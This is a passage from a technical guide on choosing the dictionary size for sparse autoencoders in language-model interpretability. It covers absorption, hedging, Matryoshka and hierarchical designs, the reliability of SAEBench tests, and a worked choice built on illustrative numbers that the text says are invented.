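For Gemma 2 2B, the hedging degree was much higher in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, and it was still above zero at 65,536, the largest size tested. Some of the decline may come from the method, which adds 64 latents whatever the dictionary's size. That enlarges a dictionary of 128 by half but one of 65,536 by only 0.1%, so a typical latent in the larger dictionary is less likely to be related to any of the new ones.

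In one case, a latent added to a dictionary of 8,192 came to activate on links to style sheets in web pages. Among the old latents, the one whose component in the new latent's direction shrank the most tracked "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links. It had apparently been representing part of the missing concept.

Shrinking a dictionary to reduce absorption increases hedging, and enlarging it to reduce hedging makes absorption more likely. In the discussion under *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, the post's author expects wider SAEs to learn cleaner features but suffer much more from absorption. There may be no size that avoids both problems for every concept.

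### A labelled-concept audit

A user can find out which losses affect the candidate dictionaries by testing concepts whose true cases are known:

1. Assemble families of concepts at several levels of generality, such as animals, dogs and poodles, with common and rare examples at each level. Count how often each occurs in the training text.
2. Collect at least 400 cases of each concept, along with random text and near misses. Set half of everything aside for the final test.
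3. Train a linear probe for each concept, and drop any concept that the probe can't detect.
4. In every dictionary, find the latent with the best F1 on the first half, then measure its precision and recall on the second.
5. Repeat the test with the best two or three latents together, counting a case as detected if any of them activates.

A recall of 80% measured on 200 test cases has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Testing on separate data matters most for large dictionaries, because they have more latents that could fit the first half of the data by chance.

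The linear probe shows whether the dictionary is at fault. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as a set of examples. They prove that a single latent in a ReLU SAE, the kind used in the original recipe, can separate a concept perfectly only if a flat boundary can divide its examples from everything else. A linear probe is trained to find such a boundary, so if it fails even with plenty of data, a single latent is unlikely to do much better at any dictionary size.

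Precision needs to reflect how common the concept is in real text. Suppose a latent activates on 90% of a concept's cases and on 0.1% of other tokens. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its precision is 99.9%. If the concept appears on one token in 10,000, the precision in ordinary text is

$$\frac{0.0001 \times 0.9}{0.0001 \times 0.9 + 0.9999 \times 0.001} \approx 8\%$$

### Reading precision and recall

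These invented results show the pattern each kind of loss tends to leave. Each cell gives the best latent's precision, then its recall.

| Concept | 16,384 latents | 65,536 latents | 262,144 latents | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chess opening | 3%, 96% | 5%, 95% | 91%, 88% | Too rare for the two smaller sizes |
| Dogs | 94%, 93% | 95%, 81% | 96%, 64% | Absorption at the larger sizes |
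| Court verdicts | 62%, 91% | 79%, 92% | 92%, 91% | Hedging at the smaller sizes |

In the two smaller dictionaries, the best latent for the chess opening is a general chess latent. It activates on nearly every mention of the opening, but most of its activations are on other text. Precision rises sharply when the opening gets its own latent. If a concept never gets its own latent, the user can compare the concept's frequency with the number of live latents to see whether a larger dictionary is likely to help.

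For dogs, precision stays high while recall falls, so the user should read the missed cases. If they are mostly poodles and huskies, and latents for those breeds activate there, absorption is the likely cause. To check, one can calculate how much of the dog information a breed latent supplies. If $p$ is the probe's direction and the breed latent has activation $z_j$ and direction $d_j$, its share is

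$$\frac{z_j\,(d_j \cdot p)}{x \cdot p}$$

Chanin and colleagues suggest this ratio as an alternative to removing latents. It takes less compute and also works in late layers, where their original measure fails. If the activation extends 5 units along the probe's direction and the poodle latent supplies 4 of them, that latent's share is 80%. The user should also compare the dog latent's average activation on poodles with its average on other dogs, because partial absorption weakens a latent's activation without reducing it to zero.

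The low precision for court verdicts comes from a latent that also activates on arrests. This resembles the chess case, but the latent is mainly about verdicts, and its precision improves gradually as related concepts get their own latents. Precision can't reveal every case of hedging. If a dog latent has some of the poodle direction mixed in, it still activates only on dogs. Detecting the mixture requires comparing the latent's decoder direction with a poodle probe and checking whether the similarity is lower in the next larger dictionary.

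A dictionary with too few latents can both miss rare concepts and produce hedging latents. When a concept has no latent, the latents for related concepts may represent part of it, as the "rel" latent did. More live latents should help with both problems if the training text has enough examples. For absorption, as for splitting, it is better to try a higher L0 at the same dictionary size first.

### Concepts nobody thought to label

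The audit can't detect the loss of a concept that isn't on the list. The Anthropic researchers could find the missing London boroughs because a complete list of boroughs exists, but there is no complete list of the concepts a language model represents, and some of them may not have names. The concepts people think to label are also likely to be more common than those they overlook, so an audit will probably overestimate a dictionary's coverage.

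The test by Tian and colleagues starts from a latent's own examples, so it can find gaps in a latent whose concept nobody listed, but it can't find a concept that has no latent. Adding rare and specialised concepts to the audit gives a better idea of where coverage starts to fail. The user should assume that coverage is no better for unlabelled concepts of similar frequency.

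## Dictionaries that offer several sizes at once

A small dictionary misses rare concepts and mixes related ones, while a large one tends to split or absorb general concepts. To get both general and specific latents, researchers have trained several dictionary sizes inside one SAE, merged the latents of a large dictionary afterwards, or built a tree of concepts into the model. The user still has to set some numbers, but a few of them are easier to change later than $m$.

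### Training nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs take their name from Russian nesting dolls. In the version from Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, the latents have a fixed order, and the user picks several prefix sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n = m$. The SAE has to reconstruct each activation from the first $m_1$ latents alone, then from the first $m_2$, and so on. Apart from the usual term for dead latents, training minimises the sum of the errors:

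$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|x - \hat{x}_{m_i}\|_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}_{m_i}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m_i$ latents. The main experiments used 65,536 latents, with smaller prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. A latent in the first group contributes to all five reconstructions, and one in the last group contributes to only one. The first group therefore does best by covering common, general features.

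The earlier example of absorption shows how nesting helps a general latent survive. Of 100 tokens that begin with S, 10 are "short". Suppose the first prefix contains only the S latent, and the full dictionary adds a latent for "short". If the S latent activates on all 100 tokens, the prefix misses only the "short" direction on 10 of them, and its total squared error is 10. If the "short" latent absorbs those 10 cases, the prefix misses both directions on them, and its error is 20. The full dictionary has no error in either case, so absorption increases the error only because the prefix is also scored. The sparsity constraint still favours absorption, so nesting makes it less likely but doesn't rule it out.

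A prefix is also a small dictionary, so its latents can reconstruct better by hedging. In this example, a single latent reconstructs the tokens best if it tilts about 6 degrees from the S direction towards "short". Adding the full dictionary's error to the loss reduces the best tilt to about 3 degrees.

### What nesting gains and costs

Bussmann and colleagues trained their SAEs on one layer of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with other designs of the same size. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

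| Measure | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

They also tested how well the most relevant latent predicted the labels in 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying a profession or a programming language. The Matryoshka SAEs beat the BatchTopK ones at every L0. At the higher L0s, splicing in the Matryoshka reconstructions damaged the language model about as little as splicing in the BatchTopK ones, despite their slightly worse fit.

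Most scores stayed level or improved as Matryoshka SAEs grew from about 4,000 to 16,000 and then 65,000 latents, while the scores of other designs often got worse. A user who is unsure how large a dictionary to train therefore takes less risk in choosing a large one with a Matryoshka SAE than with other designs.

Other teams have found similar benefits. In *When Trees Are Not Enough*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured absorption of 13% for a Matryoshka SAE and 51% for a plain one on a neighbouring layer of the same model. The Matryoshka SAE even explained slightly more variance. On Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, Matryoshka SAEs recovered the true features best, but their advantage shrank at low L0s because many latents died. An extra loss term for each prefix reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

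Bussmann and colleagues found no clear advantage for Matryoshka SAEs on small models trained to play chess. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) found a softer form of absorption in Matryoshka SAEs trained on image representations. The general latent stayed active, but its activation tended to weaken as the specific latent's grew stronger. This is a problem for someone who uses the activation to measure a concept's strength, rather than just to detect whether the concept is present.

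The prefix sizes still have to be chosen, though the choice probably doesn't need to be exact. With three prefixes instead of five, reconstruction improved and absorption got worse, so the SAE behaved more like an ordinary one. Ten prefixes reduced absorption slightly but clearly harmed reconstruction and interpretability scores. Drawing the prefix sizes at random during training worked about as well as fixing them. A reasonable default is five prefixes, each roughly twice the size of the one before.

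Nesting doesn't save compute compared with a sweep of sizes. Training with five prefixes took about 50% longer, a larger increase than the two smaller dictionaries add to the sweep suggested earlier. A prefix used by itself explains less variance than an ordinary SAE of the same size and sparsity. The reason to use a Matryoshka SAE is that its full dictionary has better general latents.

### Merging latents after training

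The user can also train one large dictionary and reduce it to a readable number of topics afterwards. Girrbach and Akata, who derived the SAE objective from a topic model, do this in five steps:

1. Train an SAE on document embeddings and freeze it.
2. Learn a word distribution for each latent. A document's predicted words are a mixture of its active latents' distributions, weighted by activation. Overall word frequencies supply 30% of the prediction, so that latents needn't account for words that are common everywhere.
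3. Place each latent in a word-embedding space, where words with similar meanings are close together, by averaging the vectors of its most probable words.
4. Group the latents with k-means into the desired number of topics.
5. Combine the word distributions in each group, giving more weight to latents with a larger average share of the activation.

Suppose a group has two latents with average shares of 3% and 1%, which give the word "goal" probabilities of 0.10 and 0.02. The merged topic gives it a probability of

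$$\frac{0.03 \times 0.10 + 0.01 \times 0.02}{0.03 + 0.01} = 0.08$$

Only the last two steps have to be repeated for a different number of topics. Topic models such as LDA need complete retraining.

Girrbach and Akata tested the topics with word intrusion. They gave a language model five of a topic's top 20 words and one intruder, and asked it to pick the intruder. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time. The model also rated how related the top words were, from 0 to 100. The table gives averages over five text collections.

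| Topics | Intruders found | Intruders found, best other model | Relatedness rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 54% | 45% | 77 |
| 100 | 51% | 38% | 78 |
| 200 | 47% | 38% | 76 |
| 300 | 44% | 33% | 74 |
| 500 | 40% | 32% | 71 |

The judge found fewer intruders as the number of topics grew, but this may exaggerate the loss of coherence, because intruders from closely related topics are harder to spot. The rating, which doesn't depend on an intruder, fell by only 6 points. On three image collections, where the words came from captions, accuracy fell from 43% to 37% and the rating barely changed.

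None of these numbers shows that one $K$ is best. Merging lets readers choose the number of topics by how much detail they want. An editor who wants an overview of a newspaper archive can look at 50 topics, and a researcher who follows one policy area can look at 500 from the same SAE. If the first choice doesn't suit them, they can cluster the latents again without retraining the SAE.

The user still has to choose the size of the original dictionary. Girrbach and Akata used one dictionary size in all these tests, so the tests don't show how the merged topics depend on $m$. The topics at different levels of detail may not nest, because k-means runs separately for each number of topics. One of the 500 topics can include latents from several of the 50. Repeatedly merging the two closest groups would produce nested topics.

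Merging latents by word meaning suits themes better than other kinds of concept. It would probably group a latent for "short" with latents for "brief" and "tall", which wouldn't repair a latent for words that begin with S. The user could cluster the decoder directions instead, but the coherence results above don't cover merging latents from a language model's token activations.

### Trees of topics

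Topic modellers have long tried to learn several levels of detail together. In 2003, David Blei, Thomas Griffiths and two colleagues introduced hierarchical LDA, which arranges topics in a tree whose depth the user fixes. Each document follows one path down from the root. At each node, it joins an existing branch or starts a new one, using the same rule that assigns data points to clusters in a Dirichlet-process mixture. The document mixes only the topics on its path. Every path includes the root, so words common to the whole collection tend to collect there, and more specific vocabulary further down.

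The model infers the number of topics, but the result depends on the depth and the concentration parameter. As with the clusters in those mixtures, there is little reason to treat the number of branches as a true count. Each document can also follow only one path, so a news story about public money for a stadium must go under either sport or local politics, although it belongs under both. Pachinko allocation, which Wei Li and Andrew McCallum introduced in 2006, lets a topic have several parents.

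### SAEs with parents and children

Hierarchical SAEs make similar assumptions about latents. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) introduces the H-SAE, which attaches a small SAE to every latent of an ordinary TopK SAE. If the "dog" latent is active, its small SAE can add one breed, such as "corgi". The design assumes that a specific concept never appears without its more general parent, that only one child of a parent is present at a time, and that a parent's children differ along only a few dimensions.

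These restrictions save a lot of compute. With 16,384 parents and 16 children each, the SAE has 262,144 child latents, but it evaluates only 512 of them on a token with 32 active parents. On Gemma 2 2B, an H-SAE with 64 children per parent reconstructed about as well as a plain SAE that needed four times the compute. Its absorption rate was also lower and rose more slowly with size.

However, every parent gets the same number of children, whether or not the concept has that many kinds. Forcing children to activate with their parents also doesn't ensure that they represent more specific concepts. When Grandien and colleagues trained an H-SAE on images, the children were usually no more specific than their parents, and many had no clear meaning.

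*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of this problem. One latent responded to words such as "today" and "morning". It was also weakly active whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" was active, so a test based only on joint activation classed the political latent as its child. The paper's design lets a child activate only when its parent does, and also trains the two to reconstruct the child's concept together. During training, it moves dead children to parents that activate often or leave a large error, but many latents still stay dead. The user sets the number of levels and the size of each.

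Shen and colleagues let a latent have several parents or none. Their AG-SAE tests whole sets of possible parents for each latent, then uses the resulting graph to train the dictionary further. In Gemma 2 2B, one latent for appellants in lawsuits had three parents, which responded to appeals, related word forms and parties to a case. All three were active on 442 of the 484 tokens that activated the child. But 65% of the active latents had neither parents nor children, so a design that puts every latent in a tree would create many spurious links.

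They compared links from several designs using three tests: whether the link still held on new data, whether the child added information beyond its parents, and whether a language model rated the link as sensible based on the latents' labels. HSAE in the table below, which is different from H-SAE, is a 2026 design by Luo and colleagues that learns several SAEs and the links between them.

| Design | Single-parent links that made sense | Links that passed all three tests |
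|---|---|---|
| AG-SAE | 77% | 70% |
| Plain SAE, linked afterwards | 69% | 41% |
| HSAE | 57% | 51% |
| Matryoshka SAE, linked afterwards | 30% | 25% |
| Tree SAE | 23% | 19% |

The judge's verdict is the fairer comparison because the first two tests resemble the criteria AG-SAE uses to choose its links. The plain SAE comes close to AG-SAE on that verdict. A simpler linking method may have hurt the Matryoshka SAE's results. Cao and colleagues found that Tree SAEs produced far more valid pairs than other designs, but they used their own test and a different language model. Until the results of independent tests agree, a user should read a sample of the links before relying on any of these trees.

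### Can a plain dictionary do the same?

Peng and colleagues found that their largest dictionaries for text embeddings recovered general and specific concepts together. They argue that a plain dictionary can do this if it is large enough and has suitable sparsity. If so, special designs may be unnecessary.

Part of the disagreement comes down to how strong a specific feature can be. Let a parent feature have strength $z_p$ and direction $a_p$, and its child $z_c$ and $a_c$. For any $\delta$,

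$$z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p - \delta z_c)\,a_p + z_c\,(a_c + \delta a_p)$$

With $\delta$ above zero, the right-hand side describes the partial absorption discussed earlier. But an SAE's activations can't be negative. If the parent has strength 1 and the child has strength 2, complete absorption ($\delta = 1$) would require the parent's latent to have an activation of −1. Peng and colleagues assume that a child can be much stronger than its parent, which rules out absorption when the reconstruction is exact. Grandien and colleagues expect the parent to be stronger on average, in which case absorption often causes no error. It is still unclear which assumption suits a language model's features.

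In Grandien and colleagues' tests, about a third of a plain TopK SAE's latents formed sensible groups of general and specific concepts, but the activations of the general latents were unreliable. The dictionaries had only about 6,000 latents, so these tests don't address the claim about large dictionaries. Bussmann and colleagues compared plain and Matryoshka SAEs at L0s up to 320, but with at most 65,536 latents. A fair test would train both designs on a language model, using a larger dictionary and a higher L0.

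### When each option is worth using

A Matryoshka SAE is the best choice for training a new dictionary for a language model when both general and specific concepts need reliable latents. It is less attractive if reconstruction matters most, as it may in circuit tracing, or if the L0 has to be very low.

Merging suits people who want to summarise a collection of documents or images and may need more than one level of detail. It works with an existing SAE, so it is the easiest option to try.

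An explicit tree is worth the extra complexity mainly for research on how concepts relate to each other. H-SAE may also help someone who needs very many specific latents but doesn't have the compute for a plain dictionary of that size, if the child latents turn out to be meaningful.

A plain dictionary is enough when a suitable public one exists or when the user mainly wants specific concepts. If its general latents miss many cases, raising the L0 is worth trying before switching to another design. For text embeddings, where the evidence for plain scaling is strongest, a large plain dictionary is a sensible starting point.

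## Testing on a task and making the choice

Fit, stability and coherence are indirect signs that a dictionary will be useful. It is more direct to try each candidate dictionary on a task and compare the results. The closer the task is to the user's purpose, the more the results should count.

### Probing for concepts and removing them

Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to recognise a labelled concept. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for SAEs, use 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying a text's language:

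1. Run the language model and the SAE on 4,000 labelled texts, and average each latent's activation over the tokens of each text.
2. Pick the one, two or five latents whose averages differ most between positive and negative texts.
3. Train a simple classifier on those latents alone.
4. Measure its accuracy on 1,000 new texts.

If a classifier using one latent detects a concept with high accuracy, that latent is mostly dedicated to the concept. A classifier using five latents can also detect a concept that is split across several of them.

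Concept removal tests the latents by switching some of them off. In spurious correlation removal, a classifier learns to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it partly relies on gender. The test then zeroes the latents most closely tied to gender and measures the classifier's accuracy on balanced data:

$$\text{score} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

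Here $A_{\text{ideal}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on unbiased data. If removing the latents raises accuracy from 60% to 74% and the ideal is 95%, the score is 14/35, or 0.4. A related test, targeted probe perturbation, removes the latents for one class, such as dentists, and checks whether this reduces recognition of dentists more than recognition of other professions.

Two more tests change the language model's output. One tries to suppress its knowledge of hazardous biology without harming its other knowledge. The other, RAVEL, edits one fact and checks that related facts stay the same. For example, after an edit, the output should place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken in Paris.

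### SAEBench results by dictionary size

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. On Gemma 2 2B, the tests disagreed about the effect of size:

| Test | Effect of a larger dictionary |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Better |
| Automated interpretation | Better |
| Sparse probing | Little difference |
| Absorption | Worse, but only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs |
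| Spurious correlation removal | Worse for most designs, better for Matryoshka SAEs |

Public Gemma Scope dictionaries with up to a million latents followed the same pattern. Fit and interpretation scores improved with size, while absorption and results on both removal tests got worse.

For most designs, larger dictionaries did worse at removal even when Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of latents removed. This suggests that the decline isn't simply due to 20 latents being a smaller part of a larger dictionary. They suspect splitting or absorption.

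Training length could also play a part, since every SAE trained on 500 million tokens, or about 122,000 per latent at the smallest size and 7,600 at the largest. It probably doesn't explain the rise in absorption, because when Ghosh and colleagues cut the training data to between 5 and 50 million tokens, absorption was often lower than with 500 million.

### Is any size worth having?

Comparing dictionaries with one another can't show whether the task needs a dictionary at all. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE classifiers with ordinary classifiers trained directly on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, using 113 datasets on subjects from grammar to fake news.

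For each dataset, the researchers trained five ordinary kinds of classifier, chose the one that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data. They then repeated the procedure with SAE classifiers added to the options. An SAE classifier did best on the validation data for 14 datasets, but adding the SAE options slightly lowered the average test score. Adding them also didn't help when training examples were scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong.

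Dictionaries of 16,000 to a million latents performed almost equally well, with the smallest ones ahead by a negligible margin, while a higher L0 clearly helped. Gao and colleagues had found that larger dictionaries generally predicted labels better on GPT-2 small, so the effect of size may depend on the model and the tasks.

A good test score can mislead. For example, a latent for "living room" identified the phrase almost perfectly in English but did little better than chance on French translations of the same texts. It responded to the English phrase rather than to the concept of a living room. A user whose purpose involves several languages should therefore test in several languages.

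If a user has labelled examples and only wants to detect a concept, an ordinary classifier is the sensible default. A dictionary is easier to justify for finding things that nobody has labelled. In one grammar dataset, a latent from the million-latent dictionary seemed to activate on ungrammatical sentences, and many of the sentences where its activation did not match the label were mislabelled. Kantamneni and colleagues later made the same discovery with an ordinary classifier, but the single latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences.

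Someone who tries dictionaries of five sizes and reports the best test score will overstate how well that dictionary works. Choosing the size on validation data and then scoring that dictionary once on test data avoids this.

A random baseline is just as important, because even poor latents can support a decent classifier. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze an SAE's decoder at random directions and trained the rest. The variance explained fell from 81% to 27%, but probing accuracy with one latent fell only from 0.77 to 0.71.

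The results also depend on the choice of datasets. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports a new design that beat existing ones on SAEBench's own probing tasks but was only marginally better on the 113 datasets.

### How small a difference can one trust?

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six SAEBench tests, including a newer probing test based on the 113 datasets. The first audit ran every test five times on the same SAE, changing only the evaluation's random seed. If the scores have a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two single runs has to exceed

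$$2.78 \times s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

to be significant at the 95% level. The factor $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both scores are noisy, and 2.78 allows for having estimated $s$ from only five runs. For the newer probing test with five latents, $s$ was 0.002, so the smallest difference to trust is about 0.008. For automated interpretation it is 0.016.

Chanin ran the tests on Gemma Scope dictionaries of two sizes from the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. The table gives averages of five runs, with the thresholds for single runs from the larger dictionary.

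| Test | 16,384 latents | 65,536 latents | Smallest difference to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 datasets, five latents | 0.806 | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Probing, SAEBench's original datasets, one latent | 0.756 | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.820 | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, ten latents | 0.287 | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.083 |

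A user who ran each test once could trust a gap of this size only for interpretation and spurious correlation removal, and a different dictionary scores better on each of those two tests.

The second audit followed four SAEs through training, because a good score should improve as an SAE learns. Both removal tests failed this check. With 50 or more latents removed, targeted probe perturbation scores got worse during training in every SAE. Spurious correlation removal scores got worse even at the standard setting of ten latents in two of the four.

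For the third audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial data from SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known, and compared the test scores with how well each SAE had recovered those features. Probing scores using 16 latents had a rank correlation of 0.49 to 0.87 with recovery, depending on the type of concept. The correlation was about zero for targeted probe perturbation. For spurious correlation removal, it was 0.65 with ten latents removed but −0.64 with 500, meaning that SAEs with better recovery tended to score worse when 500 were removed. Even with ten removed, a perfect dictionary scored below 11 of the trained SAEs.

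Chanin recommends avoiding both removal tests. Karvonen and colleagues found that scores on these tests fall as dictionary size grows, but this is weak evidence against large dictionaries if the tests are unreliable. Chanin's criticism does not extend to their absorption results, because Chanin did not audit that test.

The tests that passed, probing and automated interpretation, use only the latents' activations, so they can't show whether the decoder is right. When Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder directions so that each latent had the wrong one, the scores on both tests hardly changed. A user who plans to edit the model or trace circuits needs a test that also uses the decoder. RAVEL's main score, which fell sharply after the shuffle and had little evaluation noise, is the best candidate in the suite.

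### Variation between training runs

The thresholds of 0.008 and 0.016 cover only the noise from evaluating the same SAE again. Two SAEs of different sizes also differ by the luck of their training seeds. Suppose retraining changes the probing score with a standard deviation of 0.005. Combined with the evaluation noise of 0.002, this gives

$$\sqrt{0.005^2 + 0.002^2} \approx 0.0054$$

With the same multiplier, the smallest difference worth trusting rises from 0.008 to about 0.02. Reducing the larger part of this noise requires training more SAEs, because repeating the evaluation doesn't affect it.

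Chanin measured how much training seeds matter by training four similar Matryoshka designs with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores separated the designs reliably, and four of those were basic measures such as reconstruction error. On nine scores, including spurious correlation removal at its standard setting, a different design scored best with each seed.

The scores also agreed less when the SAEs were alike. The rankings they produced had an average correlation of 0.44 for four clearly different SAEs and 0.08 for the four similar designs. This is another reason to start with sizes a factor of four apart, since SAEs only a factor of two apart may differ too little for these tests to detect.

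### When the criteria disagree

Topic modellers have the same problem. In *Determination of the Number of Topics Intrinsically*, Bulatov, Alekseev and Vorontsov (2024) compared about 25 ways of choosing the number of topics, $K$, using only the model and its documents. They fitted several kinds of topic model to seven document collections, using three random starts each time. They then checked whether the best $K$ matched the number expected from the collection's labels or earlier work, or whether the best range of $K$ included it.

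| Method | How often its answer included the expected number |
|---|---|
| AIC | 58% |
| BIC | 46% |
| Rényi entropy, best setting | 43% |
| Minimum description length | 41% |
| Coherence | 21% |
| Average cosine distance between topics | 9% |
| Held-out perplexity | 2% |

The simple penalties did best, though they were wrong about half the time. They counted only the parameters for words in topics, not each document's topic proportions, so they were much lighter than the full BIC penalty for LDA. Perplexity almost never had a useful minimum. Coherence tended to fall as $K$ grew, which often made the smallest $K$ look best. Measures of how different the topics are gave values of $K$ several times larger than the other methods did. Rényi entropy was right 18% to 43% of the time, depending on a cut-off the user sets.

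The answers also changed with the type of topic model, its settings and sometimes the random start. Bulatov and colleagues conclude that the number of topics depends mainly on the model and the method, and that users should tune it for their purpose. The expected numbers are also debatable. For a collection of Russian Wikipedia articles, Bulatov and colleagues list both 10 and 90, because the articles have broad categories and narrower ones within them.

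Agreement between methods doesn't prove much either. On a set of 220 news articles, three quite different methods all gave about seven topics, but the expected number was five.

When criteria favor different dictionary sizes, the disagreement may just be noise, so the first things to check are the thresholds and the spread between seeds. If the disagreement is too large for these to explain, the criteria are probably measuring different effects of size. Interpretation scores that rise while recall for general concepts falls suggest that the new latents are narrow and absorb cases from broader ones. If the number of recurring latents grows while probing scores stay flat, the new latents may cover concepts outside the probing tasks.

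Averaging the criteria into one score would hide all this, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that the weights would be arbitrary. It is better to set minimum requirements on most criteria, then choose from the sizes that meet them the one that scores best on the criterion closest to the intended use.

### A worked choice

The numbers in this table are invented. They represent averages over three training seeds, with L0 chosen separately for each dictionary size. Between seeds, FVU varied by up to 0.01, probing accuracy by up to 0.006 and recall by up to 0.02.

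| Measure | 4,096 | 16,384 | 65,536 | 262,144 | 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FVU outside PC1 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Live latents | 4,090 | 16,100 | 62,000 | 215,000 | 430,000 |
| Stable latents (matched in both other seeds) | 3,500 | 12,600 | 40,000 | 108,000 | 131,000 |
| Coherence, common latents | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Coherence, rare latents | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
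| Duplicates, share of live latents | 0.5% | 1% | 3% | 7% | 22% |
| Recall, general concepts | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Recall, rare concepts | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Probing accuracy, five latents | 0.781 | 0.803 | 0.806 | 0.801 | 0.795 |

Recall here counts only latents with a precision of at least 80%.

Before training, the user decided to reject any dictionary with an FVU above 0.30, because in pilot runs a worse fit damaged the language model too much. This rules out the dictionary with 4,096 latents. The next larger size improves on it by far more than the spread between seeds, so 4,096 latents is too few.

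The user also decided to stop enlarging the dictionary once fewer than 10% of the added latents were stable. The yields for the four increases in size are 74%, 56%, 35% and 3%. Training the largest dictionary for twice as long raises the last figure only to 5%, so 1,048,576 latents are too many. The other rows support this, because more than a fifth of the largest dictionary's live latents are duplicates and it has no better recall for rare concepts than the next size down.

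The three remaining sizes differ by at most 0.005 in probing score and at most 0.01 in coherence score. Both differences are below Chanin's thresholds, even without counting the variation between seeds. Neither test distinguishes them, so the choice depends on what the autoencoder is for.

One team wants to trace how broad concepts, such as law and medicine, influence the model's answers. It needs latents that miss few cases and a map with as few nodes as possible. It should choose 16,384 latents, the size at which recall for general concepts is highest (0.91).

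Another team is looking for obscure knowledge that nobody has listed, such as rare toxins or little-known software flaws. It should choose 262,144 latents, because recall for rare concepts is 0.84 at that size and 0.64 at the next size down. Only half the live latents are stable, so the team should check that any important discovery also appears in an autoencoder trained with another seed.

The middle size, 65,536 latents, suits neither team. Someone who needs both kinds of concept would do better with two dictionaries or a Matryoshka SAE.

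The first team should also repeat the comparison at a higher L0 before choosing a size. If recall for general concepts at 65,536 latents then rises to about 0.91, the larger dictionary would fit better without missing more cases.

Finally, suppose an ordinary classifier trained on the same activations has a probing accuracy of 0.89. A third team that has labels for its concepts and only wants to detect them should use that classifier, because every dictionary in the table is much less accurate.

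### What to report

Other people can judge the choice if the report includes:

- the purpose, and the rules for rejecting a size that the user set before seeing the results
- the language model, the layer, the training text and the number of training tokens
- every size tried, including the rejected ones, with its L0 and number of live latents
- the scores at each size, with the number of latents that were too rare to score
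- the number of training seeds and evaluation runs, with the spread for each
- the labelled datasets and the judge model
- the scores of an ordinary classifier and a random dictionary on the same tasks
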